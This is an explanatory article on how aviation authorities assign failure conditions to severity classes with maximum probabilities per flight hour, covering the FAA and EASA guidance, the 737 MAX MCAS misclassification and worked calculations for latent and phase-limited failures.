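# Severity classes and maximum failure rates per hour in aircraft and road-vehicle safety

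## The documents, terms and steps of an aircraft safety assessment

Before an airline can fly a new type of airliner, the manufacturer must show an aviation authority that failures in the aircraft's systems will be rare enough, given the harm they could cause. Engineers sort the possible failures into five severity classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and authorities publish a maximum probability per flight hour for every class except the mildest. For catastrophic failures, the maximum is one in a billion. Engineers have since adapted this scheme from civil aviation to road vehicles and, more recently, to systems that contain machine learning.

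A pilot flying in cloud cannot see the horizon and relies on instruments for the airplane's attitude, meaning its pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings level or banked). A typical airliner shows attitude on a primary display in front of each pilot and on a smaller standby display between them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, classifies the loss of all three as catastrophic in its 2014 guide to cockpit displays, *AC 25-11B*. Losing only the two primary displays is major or hazardous, depending on the design. Misleading attitude on both primary displays is catastrophic, and therefore more severe than losing them, presumably because pilots are unlikely to doubt two displays that agree.

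### Failures, errors and failure conditions

A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or people and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The loss of all attitude information in the cockpit is an example. Engineers set limits on failure conditions and classify them instead of individual parts, because the same broken part may matter a great deal in one installation and hardly at all in another.

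A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. It can be a loss of function, as when a display's power supply stops working, or a malfunction, as when a sensor reports a bank angle that is ten degrees out. An error is a mistake by a person in requirements, design, implementation, operation or maintenance. If a technician plugs a display into the wrong connector, the mistake is an error and the blank screen that follows is a failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that engineers usually cite as AC 25.1309-1B, states that errors may cause failures but do not count as failures.

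The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews or mechanics, so the calculation does not include numbers for them. If a manufacturer relies on the pilots to notice a failed display and switch to another, it has to show that they will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to act in time. If they cannot, the task or the system has to change.

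Failures also differ in their cause. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown, such as a solder joint in a display cracking after years of vibration. Nobody can predict when a given joint will crack, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from records of thousands of similar joints. A systematic failure results from a design error and recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, if a mistake in display software blanks the screen whenever the airplane banks past a certain angle, every display running that software will go blank past that angle, so a second identical display gives no protection against this failure.

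The FAA intends its probability figures only for what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors, in practice mainly random hardware failures. It addresses design errors through development assurance, planned checks that become more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe.

### The rule, the circular and the recommended practices

The legal requirement is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It applies to transport category airplanes, broadly airliners and larger business jets. In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended it to its present wording, effective 26 September.

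The rule sets its limits in words, not in figures such as "one in a billion." Each catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure; each hazardous one must be extremely remote, and each major one remote. Section 25.4 defines these words by how often a failure condition may be expected to occur across a fleet. For instance, an extremely improbable failure condition is one that nobody expects to happen on any airplane of the type during the type's entire service life.

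The one figure in Section 25.1309 is 1/1000, which the 2024 amendment added for latent failures, meaning failures that nobody detects when they occur. For example, the standby display might have been dead for weeks without anyone noticing when one further failure takes out both primary displays. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophic failure condition, and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA now asks the manufacturer to show that more fault tolerance would be impractical, that the catastrophe would still be remote once the hidden failure is present, and that the hidden failures which could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1/1000.

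The powers of ten are in the advisory circular, which the FAA dated three days after the rule appeared. Such a circular describes one acceptable way to show compliance. It does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another way. The FAA calls these figures guidelines, meant to supplement engineering judgement, and treats meeting them as some of the necessary evidence but perhaps not all of it.

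The corresponding European texts, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), are the certification specification CS 25.1309 and its guidance, AMC 25.1309. The five classes and their probabilities are now the same in Europe and the United States, but the previous edition of the American circular, from 1988, stayed in force until 2024. In that edition, "major" covered what are now the major and hazardous classes, and "improbable" covered both remote and extremely remote, so these words may have a wider meaning in older American safety documents.

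Many engineers learned the scheme from SAE International's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010) rather than from these texts. SAE International is a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineering, and ARP stands for Aerospace Recommended Practice. ARP4754A covers the orderly development of an aircraft and its systems. It reproduces the classes and probability terms from the regulators' guidance, which is why people often mistakenly believe that it imposes the failure-rate limits.

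The same is true of its successor, SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), which covers topics such as validation (whether the requirements are the right ones) and verification (whether the finished system meets them). For safety assessment, it refers readers to a companion volume, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023), a revision of the 1996 ARP4761. ARP4761A describes the methods of analysis and states that other processes may be equally effective.

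Both recommended practices get their standing in certification from the regulators. The FAA accepts their methods as valid when correctly applied but does not require anyone to use them. EASA proposed to amend AMC 25.1309 to take account of ARP4754A. Following the practices may be less voluntary than the FAA's position suggests, because the FAA also describes ARP4754 as the industry standard of practice for highly integrated or complex systems. EUROCAE's *ED-79B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the European counterpart of ARP4754B, likewise presents its guidelines as industry best practices. A manufacturer that used a different method would presumably have to justify the whole method to the authority, as well as show that its airplane is safe.

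The mapping from class to limit, as the FAA gives it in the circular, is as follows.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Probability word | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew; some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
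| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ (1 in 1 billion) |

The small raised number gives the number of zeros, so 10⁻³ means 1/1,000, or one in a thousand. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each class above minor. An airplane that flew day and night without landing would log a thousand hours in about six weeks, 100,000 hours in a little over eleven years, ten million hours in about 1,140 years, and a billion hours in about 114,000 years.

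The FAA words each of these limits as "on the order of" a figure because data on component failures are seldom precise enough to support a more exact limit. For minor failure conditions, it gives the figure only as a reference and does not ask for a calculation.

### From the blank displays to a finished assessment

The assessment begins early in the project with a functional hazard assessment (FHA), which identifies the failure conditions and classifies them. Engineers list the functions of the airplane and then of each system, and ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. For example, one function is to show the pilots the airplane's attitude. The team considers the loss of this information on one display, on both primary displays and on all three displays, and then considers a wrong reading in each of these cases. At the level of the whole airplane, the answers do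 not depend on how the designers will build the function, so the FHA can start before anyone has chosen a display.

For each failure condition, the team judges the effect on the airplane, the crew and everyone else, and assigns a class. Manufacturers must do this even where published examples exist, because the FAA has to agree to the classification for the particular design. A failure condition can move into a higher class if a display has extra capability or if there are fewer ways to cope with its loss. Where the effect is in doubt, a simulator or flight test may settle it. The condition with three blank displays is classed as catastrophic, so its failure-rate objective is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and no single failure may cause it.

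The next step is the preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA), which checks a proposed design against those objectives and divides the limit among its parts. It often uses a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the combinations of failures that would cause it below. For example, all attitude information is lost if the primary displays and the standby both fail. Each branch receives a share of the objective, which becomes a requirement for the equipment's manufacturer.

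Designers cannot divide the objective for losing all three displays entirely as they like, because each branch is also a failure condition with its own limit. The FAA lists loss of the standby displays as major, and loss of all primary attitude displays as at least major, so neither may happen more often than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If both losses occur at that rate and are independent, the probability of both during a one-hour flight that begins with all three displays working is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is one tenth of the objective.

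The arithmetic is easy in this case, but showing that the displays are independent is hard. The FAA warns that an integrated standby display may connect to many other components, including power supplies and sensors, and that these connections can undo its independence from the primary instruments. If one power supply fed all three screens and failed once in a million hours, the loss of all attitude displays would be a thousand times more frequent than the limit allows. The design would also break the rule whatever the failure rate, because a single failure would cause a catastrophic failure condition.

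For this reason, a preliminary assessment produces both numerical requirements and requirements for separation, such as a separate battery for the standby display or a different type of processor. Engineers look for shared causes of failure by examining each zone of the airplane for equipment that could damage its neighbours, studying outside events such as fire or a bird strike, and searching for design and manufacturing mistakes that several supposedly independent units might have in common.

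When the design is complete, the system safety assessment (SSA) checks whether it meets the requirements. Engineers now work upwards from the equipment as built. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each element can fail and trace each failure's effects on the system and the airplane. They enter the failure rates into the fault tree and compare the result at the top with 10⁻⁹. They also have to justify their assumptions. If the standby display can fail silently, the calculation depends on how often the display is checked, and that check may become a mandatory maintenance task for every operator of the type.

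Checking each system separately can miss combinations of failure conditions that are tolerable alone but may not be tolerable together. For example, the FAA rates the loss of all navigation displays and the loss of all radio communication as major individually, but losing both is catastrophic if the crew cannot restore the navigation displays. The last step, the aircraft safety assessment, therefore combines the system assessments to evaluate the airplane as a whole.

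Only some of the listed failure conditions go through all of these steps. For those with a minor effect or none, the FAA generally accepts the functional hazard assessment and an appraisal showing that the equipment cannot disturb anything more important. For major ones, a good service record on a similar airplane is often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic ones normally require detailed analysis, usually with numbers, though a very simple and conventional installation may pass on engineering judgement alone. However, a manufacturer cannot rely on a calculated 10⁻⁹ if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

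## What puts a failure in a severity class

The class that a team assigns in the functional hazard assessment determines most of what follows, including the failure-rate objective and the depth of analysis. The FAA describes assigning the class as necessarily qualitative. Engineers and pilots imagine the failure condition, judge its effects, and compare them with written definitions. Because neighbouring limits differ by a factor of 100, a team that chooses a class one step too low allows the failure condition to occur 100 times too often. Later calculations will not reveal the mistake because they only compare the design with the limit for the chosen class.

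### Three tests for each class

The definitions cover the effect on the airplane, the flight crew, and everyone else, including passengers, cabin crew and mechanics working beside a parked airplane.

| Severity class | Airplane | Flight crew | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No loss of capability or safety | No extra work | Inconvenience |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | Physical discomfort |
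| Major | Significant loss of capability or safety margin | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Physical distress, possibly injuries |
| Hazardous | Large loss of capability or safety margin | Distress, or so much work that they may make mistakes or leave tasks unfinished | Serious or fatal injury to a small number |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Two or more deaths |

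Any one of the three effects is enough to put a failure condition in a class. A failure condition that injures nobody and barely affects how the airplane flies is still classed as hazardous if it leaves the pilots too busy to do their jobs reliably.

The FAA does not quantify "slight," "significant" or "large." It gives a number only for the catastrophic class, where "multiple fatalities" means two or more. The hazardous class allows for fatal injury to a "relatively small number" of people other than the pilots, so the two definitions together seem to allow exactly one death in that class. The FAA also wants any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing classed as catastrophic, unless another of its circulars says otherwise, so a team does not have to estimate how many people would survive a crash.

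A failure's severity class does not depend on whether the equipment is required by law. Transponders and position lights are required on airliners, yet their failure may never be worse than minor. Automatic flight systems are optional, but some of their failures could be catastrophic.

### What moves a failure condition up or down

The same failure can be a nuisance in clear weather at cruising height and a serious threat during a landing in fog. The FAA therefore asks the team to consider "intensifying factors", such as the phase of flight, the weather, the length of the flight and the time needed to reach another airport. Smoke in the cockpit or a lost radio link can also make the original problem harder for the pilots to handle. The team has to combine such factors only if it expects them to occur together.

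Alleviating factors can make the class less severe. One is another system that keeps doing the same job, like the standby display when the two primary displays fail. Pilot action can also count. If the pilots can recognise the failure condition and deal with it, the team may classify the situation after they have acted. The action must not demand exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks, and it must appear in the airplane's flight manual. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace sound design.

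The credit is also all or nothing. The calculation has no numbers for crew errors, so an action that meets the conditions counts as done. Suppose a failure condition would destroy the airplane unless the pilots corrected it, and the team relies on them to do so and rates the condition major. The condition may then occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep crashes from this cause within the catastrophic limit of one in a billion hours, the pilots could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but nobody has to show that they are that reliable.

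The FAA asks what would happen if the pilots did nothing or reacted late. A severe outcome usually leads to a closer look at the warnings and the expected response, but not necessarily to a higher class. Car engineers instead grade the driver's chance of keeping control separately from severity and exposure.

### Wrong readings and combined failures

Crew credit helps to explain why misleading attitude displays are rated as more severe than blank ones. Pilots can cope with a blank screen by turning to the standby instrument, but their normal response to a believable wrong reading, such as rolling to correct a bank that isn't there, creates the danger. Even a complex system can have a short list of malfunctions to rate. For a system that predicts windshear (a sudden change of wind), the FAA reduces the list to false alerts, misleading information and loss of prediction.

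The loss of a warning can also be a failure condition. If the monitor that should report a fault has stopped working, the pilots will not know to correct it. The FAA wants such a loss classed as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

Some protective equipment is harder to assign to a severity class because its failure has no effect on an ordinary flight. For example, a failed fire-suppression system in the cargo hold matters only if there is a fire. If such a system has no backup, the FAA asks that any single failure that removes the protection meet the criteria for a major failure condition.

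Failure conditions that are minor individually may be hazardous or catastrophic together. For example, an electrical fault might disable six unrelated pieces of equipment, with each loss requiring the pilots to complete one short checklist. Under the crew test, any one of these losses is minor because it only slightly increases the pilots' work. But if all six occur during an approach in bad weather, the pilots could be unable to fly accurately, which is at least hazardous.

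### The Boeing 737 MAX

One well-documented misclassification involved the Boeing 737 MAX, an updated 737 with larger engines. During development, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. As part of the remedy, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

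MCAS moved the stabilizer only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when an angle-of-attack sensor's reading passed a threshold. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches, which also move the stabilizer, and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement, according to the Indonesian accident report as quoted by AirInsight.

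Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS as major within the normal flight envelope (the usual range of speeds and manoeuvres), according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had classed the loss of MCAS as minor and one MCAS failure condition as hazardous. To meet the limit for the hazardous condition, Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by a 1/1,000 chance that the airplane would be in the relevant part of its envelope. The system could therefore fail a thousand times as often and still meet the limit. The JATR thought the 1/1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

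The major rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column growing heavy, and would immediately trim the airplane back. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the existing procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

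The timing came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move a little over one degree, a movement Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. MCAS would reach its 2.5-degree limit in about nine seconds. The JATR team found no studies supporting the FAA's figures, but it did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

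Boeing checked its classification in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, without simulating a cause such as a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. A false high reading from this sensor also disturbs the airspeed and altitude displays and sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom instead of the several that airline pilots would face at once.

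The sources differ on how far the tests went. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered MCAS movement up to its maximum. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found no simulator test of the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or of repeated activations. Both accounts may be true if the tests used an earlier, lower maximum. Boeing had reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim each time.

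According to the JATR, Boeing also left the system safety assessment unchanged after adding the low-speed function, because it regarded high speed as the critical case. A separate study of combined failures had already rated the worst sensor case, one sensor lost and the other wrong, as catastrophic. Boeing did not revisit that study when it introduced MCAS, so it did not examine what a single wrong sensor could now do.

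On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back. MCAS later activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly offset. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after takeoff, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), and all 189 people on board died.

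A different crew had flown the same airplane with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the trim back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and completed the flight with manual trim.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the airplane was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Judging by the flight data, the electric trim was probably on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, the nose dropped, and all 157 people on board died.

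Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the pilots bear. In its final report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) blamed mechanical and design problems together with a lack of proper pilot training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). The committee also judged Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major," as quoted by AirlineRatings.

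Ethiopian investigators found that the probable cause of the second 737 MAX crash was repeated MCAS inputs triggered by a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB objected that a crew following existing procedures could have recovered the airplane, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator of the type four months before the crash.

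Even if the NTSB is right that a well-prepared crew could recover the airplane, this does little to support the major rating, which required crews in general to do so almost every time. Two of the three flights the NTSB describes ended in a crash. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with one failure in 10,000.

A higher class would have required Boeing to do more rigorous analysis. That analysis could have exposed significant problems in the design, according to the Indonesian findings reported by Insurance Journal (2019). A catastrophic rating would also have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the failure. In its review of the airplane, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue, followed by MCAS's repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply.

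### What changed afterwards

The FAA ordered four design changes before the airplane could return to service. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists them, including new flight control software to prevent false activation and an alert for when the two sensors disagree.

Congress addressed the assessment process in Section 115 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. In response, the FAA emphasised in its 2024 circular that manufacturers should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them. The FAA also tells manufacturers to consult human factors specialists, as appropriate, alongside pilots and engineers, and to consider what happens if the crew performs the assumed action badly or not at all. In 2019, the JATR team had called the 1988 edition "geriatric guidance" and urged the FAA to hurry the revision,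 which took almost five more years.

The reform is narrower than the NTSB's criticism. In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when predicting how pilots will respond. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule addresses. None of them is from these seven, although one asks for better justification of assumptions in designs with new technology. The FAA may be acting on the seven by other means, but under the 2024 circular, safety analyses still treat a crew action as performed if reviewers accept it.

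### How much weight judgement can bear

It makes sense to leave classification to experts, because a new failure condition has no service record to draw on. People who have flown and built similar airplanes know things about the effects of a failure that no database contains, and they only have to choose among five broad ranks. Assigning a probability to pilot error might also make matters worse, because the figure would be invented but would look more certain than an honest judgement. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint FAA and industry study that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

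The overall safety record is also good. The JATR chair said certification played a major role in achieving a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed, so the record is only indirect evidence that the classifications are right.

Choosing the severity class is the step with the largest consequences and the one engineers can measure least. The FAA may accept a calculated probability two or three times the limit as being "on the order of" the limit, but classifying a catastrophic failure as major loosens the limit itself by a factor of 10,000. Choosing too low a class also tends to hide the mistake, because the manufacturer can then skip the detailed analysis most likely to reveal it.

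Outside review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the review of MCAS was weak. The JATR team found that the FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, and received it too late to influence the design. The team also had the impression that Boeing used these assessments to document a design it had already chosen.

This objection is strong, but it does not require replacing judgement with a number. JATR members recommended that the FAA re-examine every major hazard for which pilot action is a key protection, to see whether it could be catastrophic. In effect, this would mean classifying each such failure condition twice, with and without the pilots' help. The NTSB wanted better evidence about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. It thought that more rigorous ways of testing this probably existed by 2019, but that they were still neither commonly used nor compulsory.

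## What probability per flight hour measures

A limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to an average over many airplanes and many years. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers expect a failure condition to occur over the entire operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. If engineers expect five occurrences in 50 million hours, the average probability is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

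Nobody can count future failures, so engineers normally calculate the figure from a typical flight. Appendix F of the FAA's 2024 circular contains the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Estimate the average flight by dividing the hours the fleet will fly by the number of flights it will make. Taxiing time counts where it matters.
2. Calculate the probability of the failure condition on a given flight of that length.
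3. Add up the probabilities for all the flights in the relevant period, such as the life of the airplane, and divide by the number of flights.
4. Divide the result by the length of the average flight in hours.

If there are N flights of T hours each, and P₁ is the probability on the first flight, P₂ on the second and so on, then:

average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) ÷ (N × T)

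The third step matters because the probability can differ between flights of equal length, for example when a hidden failure becomes more likely over time.

The average probability per flight hour is a prediction for one failure condition. A failure rate is the chance per hour, at a particular moment, that a part which is still working will fail. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* describes failure rates as the "root" numbers in a fault tree, which engineers use before they account for how long a failure can stay hidden or do harm. A probability per flight is not divided by the flight's length, so a failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has a probability of 10⁻⁸ on a ten-hour flight. An accident rate counts past crashes from every cause, including the crew and maintenance errors that the prediction leaves out.

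Probability per flight and probability per flight hour are easy to mix up. In a worked example in the FAA circular, a part fails at a rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on a 2.5-hour flight. Its probability of failing is therefore 1.625 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, but the FAA labels that number "per flight hour." The error is harmless there because both figures are well below the limit.

### From a failure rate to a probability

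The simplest case is a single part that someone checks before every flight. Call its failure rate λ (lambda) and suppose that the rate never changes. In any short time dt, a part that is still working fails with probability λ × dt, so the probability that it is still working shrinks by that fraction. Repeating this over a flight of T hours leaves a probability of exp(−λT) that the part still works, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability that it has failed is the remainder:

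P = 1 − exp(−λT) ≈ λT

The approximation λT is always too high, but the error is tiny when λT is small. For a part that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, λT is too high by about 0.0025% on a five-hour flight and by about 0.5% over 1,000 hours.

Dividing λT by the flight length T gives λ, so for a single part checked before every flight, the average probability per flight hour equals the failure rate. This may be why people often treat the two as the same.

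They differ when a failure condition requires two failures. In the earlier example of the blank attitude displays, the primary displays and the standby each failed at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the probability of losing both on a one-hour flight was 10⁻¹⁰. On a ten-hour flight, the probability of each loss is about 10⁻⁴, and the probability of losing both is about 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, ten times the earlier figure for the same displays.

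Engineers who use a constant failure rate assume that a part with 20,000 hours of use is as likely to fail in the next hour as a part with 200. Real parts often fail more when they are new, because some have manufacturing defects, and when they are old, because they wear out. The FAA asks for the "mature" rate, which applies between those two periods. If a part's rate changes during the airplane's life, engineers can use a reliability analysis to decide when operators must replace it.

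Suppose a type of bearing never fails before 18,000 hours and always fails by 22,000, with failures spread evenly in between. Its average life is 20,000 hours, so its average failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. But the actual rate is zero for the first 18,000 hours, and for a bearing still working at 20,000 hours it is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the average. If an airplane relies on two such bearings, both still working at 20,000 hours, the chance of losing both on a short flight is about a hundred times what it would be at the average rate. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to consider the ageing of similar backup parts when they schedule maintenance.

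Changes in the failure rate within a flight are easier to handle. A part may fail more often during takeoff, when vibration is high, than during cruise. The FAA's formula adds up the rate over each phase of the flight. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an article on an unsigned mathematics website, proves that only the mean rate over the flight affects the result. The algebra is sound because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, which sum to the mean rate times the length of the flight.

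Calculations based on the average flight can also be misleading. Suppose half of a fleet's flights last two hours and half last eight, so the average is five, and a slow leak becomes dangerous six hours after it starts. A five-hour flight would end before any leak became dangerous, so the calculated probability is zero. But on an eight-hour flight, any leak that starts in the first two hours will become dangerous. If leaks start at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the true figure for the fleet is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is too high for a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. The FAA requires a better model of the flight in such cases and gives fluid leakage as its example. For twin-engine airplanes approved to fly far from any airport, it wants manufacturers to use the longest flight with the longest diversion.

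### Failures that stay hidden

If a backup fails silently, the length of a flight matters much less than the time until somebody checks the backup. The FAA defines "exposure time" as the period from when an item was last known to be working to when it will next be known to be working.

Suppose an active part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour and its backup fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour. The crew notices at once if the active part fails, but mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 flight hours. The failure condition occurs if both have failed.

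Just after a check, the backup is almost certainly working. After 1,000 hours, the probability that it has failed is about 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 1 in 100. Because this probability rises almost in a straight line, its average over the interval is half as much, or 1 in 200. Multiplying by the active part's failure rate gives the average probability per flight hour:

10⁻⁷ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

With the value at the end of the interval, the result is twice as high:

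10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹

The four steps in Appendix F lead to the same average. With five-hour flights, there are 200 flights between checks. On flight k, the probability that both parts have failed by landing is about (5 × 10⁻⁷) × (k × 5 × 10⁻⁵). Averaging this over the 200 flights and dividing by five hours gives 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

Risk varies widely around the average. The last flight before the check is 200 times as risky as the first one after it, and its probability per flight hour reaches the catastrophic limit. This is one reason the FAA sets a separate limit of 1/1000 on latent failures, which this backup would exceed tenfold.

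The check interval affects the result as much as the quality of the parts does. If mechanics checked the backup every 100 hours, the average would fall to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If they never checked it during a life of 60,000 hours, the average would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 25 times the catastrophic limit, with the same two parts. (The straight-line approximation would give 3 × 10⁻⁸, because λT is no longer small.)

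Engineers sometimes use the probability at the end of the interval instead of the average. In an example fault tree, the FAA assigns a probability of 4 × 10⁻³ to a part that fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and has an exposure time of 1,000 hours. With one hidden failure, this overstates the average by a factor of two, which errs on the safe side. The difference will seldom decide whether a design passes. For example, ASTM's *F3309/F3309M-24* (2024), a standard for small aircraft, allows a result "on the order of" a limit to be up to half an order of magnitude above it, or about 3.2 times as high.

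### Hazards confined to part of a flight

Some failures are dangerous only at certain times. A fault in an automatic landing system may be harmless for nine hours of a flight and catastrophic in the last minute. The FAA calls the period when a failure may affect the aircraft the "at-risk time".

Suppose such a fault has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on each landing. If the average flight lasts ten hours, dividing by ten gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, half the catastrophic limit. The FAA does not accept this calculation. If a failure condition occurs only in certain phases of flight, the FAA wants the design to meet the limit during those phases "rather than allowing the risk to be averaged out" over the flight. The manufacturer therefore divides the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, five times the limit.

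EASA takes a similar position on flight controls that jam just before landing. In service, control surfaces have jammed at a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Multiplying the lower rate by an at-risk time of 30 seconds would give about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per landing, which would make a jam appear extremely improbable. Manufacturers may use service data to argue that such a jam is extremely improbable, but EASA allows this only as a last resort and "without use of at-risk time."

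Without the one-hour rule, the hourly figure for a hazard that arises once per flight depends on flight length. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* illustrates this with two systems. One fails catastrophically at a steady 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other fails at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour during the first 30 minutes of each flight and never afterwards. The last column of the table adds the result of the FAA's one-hour rule.

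| System | Average flight | Probability per flight | Divided by flight length | Divided by one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady risk | 10 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Rule does not apply |
| Steady risk | 2 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | Rule does not apply |
| First 30 minutes only | 10 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| First 30 minutes only | 2 hours | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

Moving the second system from ten-hour to two-hour flights multiplies its probability per flight hour by five, which is too much to count as "on the order of" the limit. The increase in risk is real, because the airplane takes off more often in the same number of hours. In ten million flight hours, an airplane type takes off one million times if its flights last ten hours and five million times if they last two, so the chance of a catastrophe in those hours rises from about 1 in 100 to about 5 in 100.

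MathPages uses this example to argue against the one-hour rule. It says engineers divide by flight length so that one limit can keep deaths per passenger-mile equal for short-range and long-range airplanes. Large airliners cruise at similar speeds, so hours can stand in for miles. A passenger on a ten-hour flight faces the same total risk from both systems, and it doesn't matter to the passenger whether that risk falls in the first half hour or is spread over the whole flight.

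That argument is right if the aim is equal risk per mile. It also means that a long-range airplane's landing system could be five times as likely to fail on each landing as the system on an airplane that makes two-hour flights. The FAA's rule prevents this by treating every landing alike. The rule is stricter for flights longer than an hour, so its main drawback is probably cost. It is more lenient for flights shorter than an hour. On a 30-minute flight, dividing by one hour gives a figure half as large as dividing by the flight length.

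### The dispute over Appendix F

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* makes a more serious complaint, that the FAA rewrote the procedure's third step after the public had commented on the draft and made the step "incoherent." The article is unsigned, although its author reports having helped write the recent update of ARP4761. Readers can check most of its claims against the two versions of the FAA's text.

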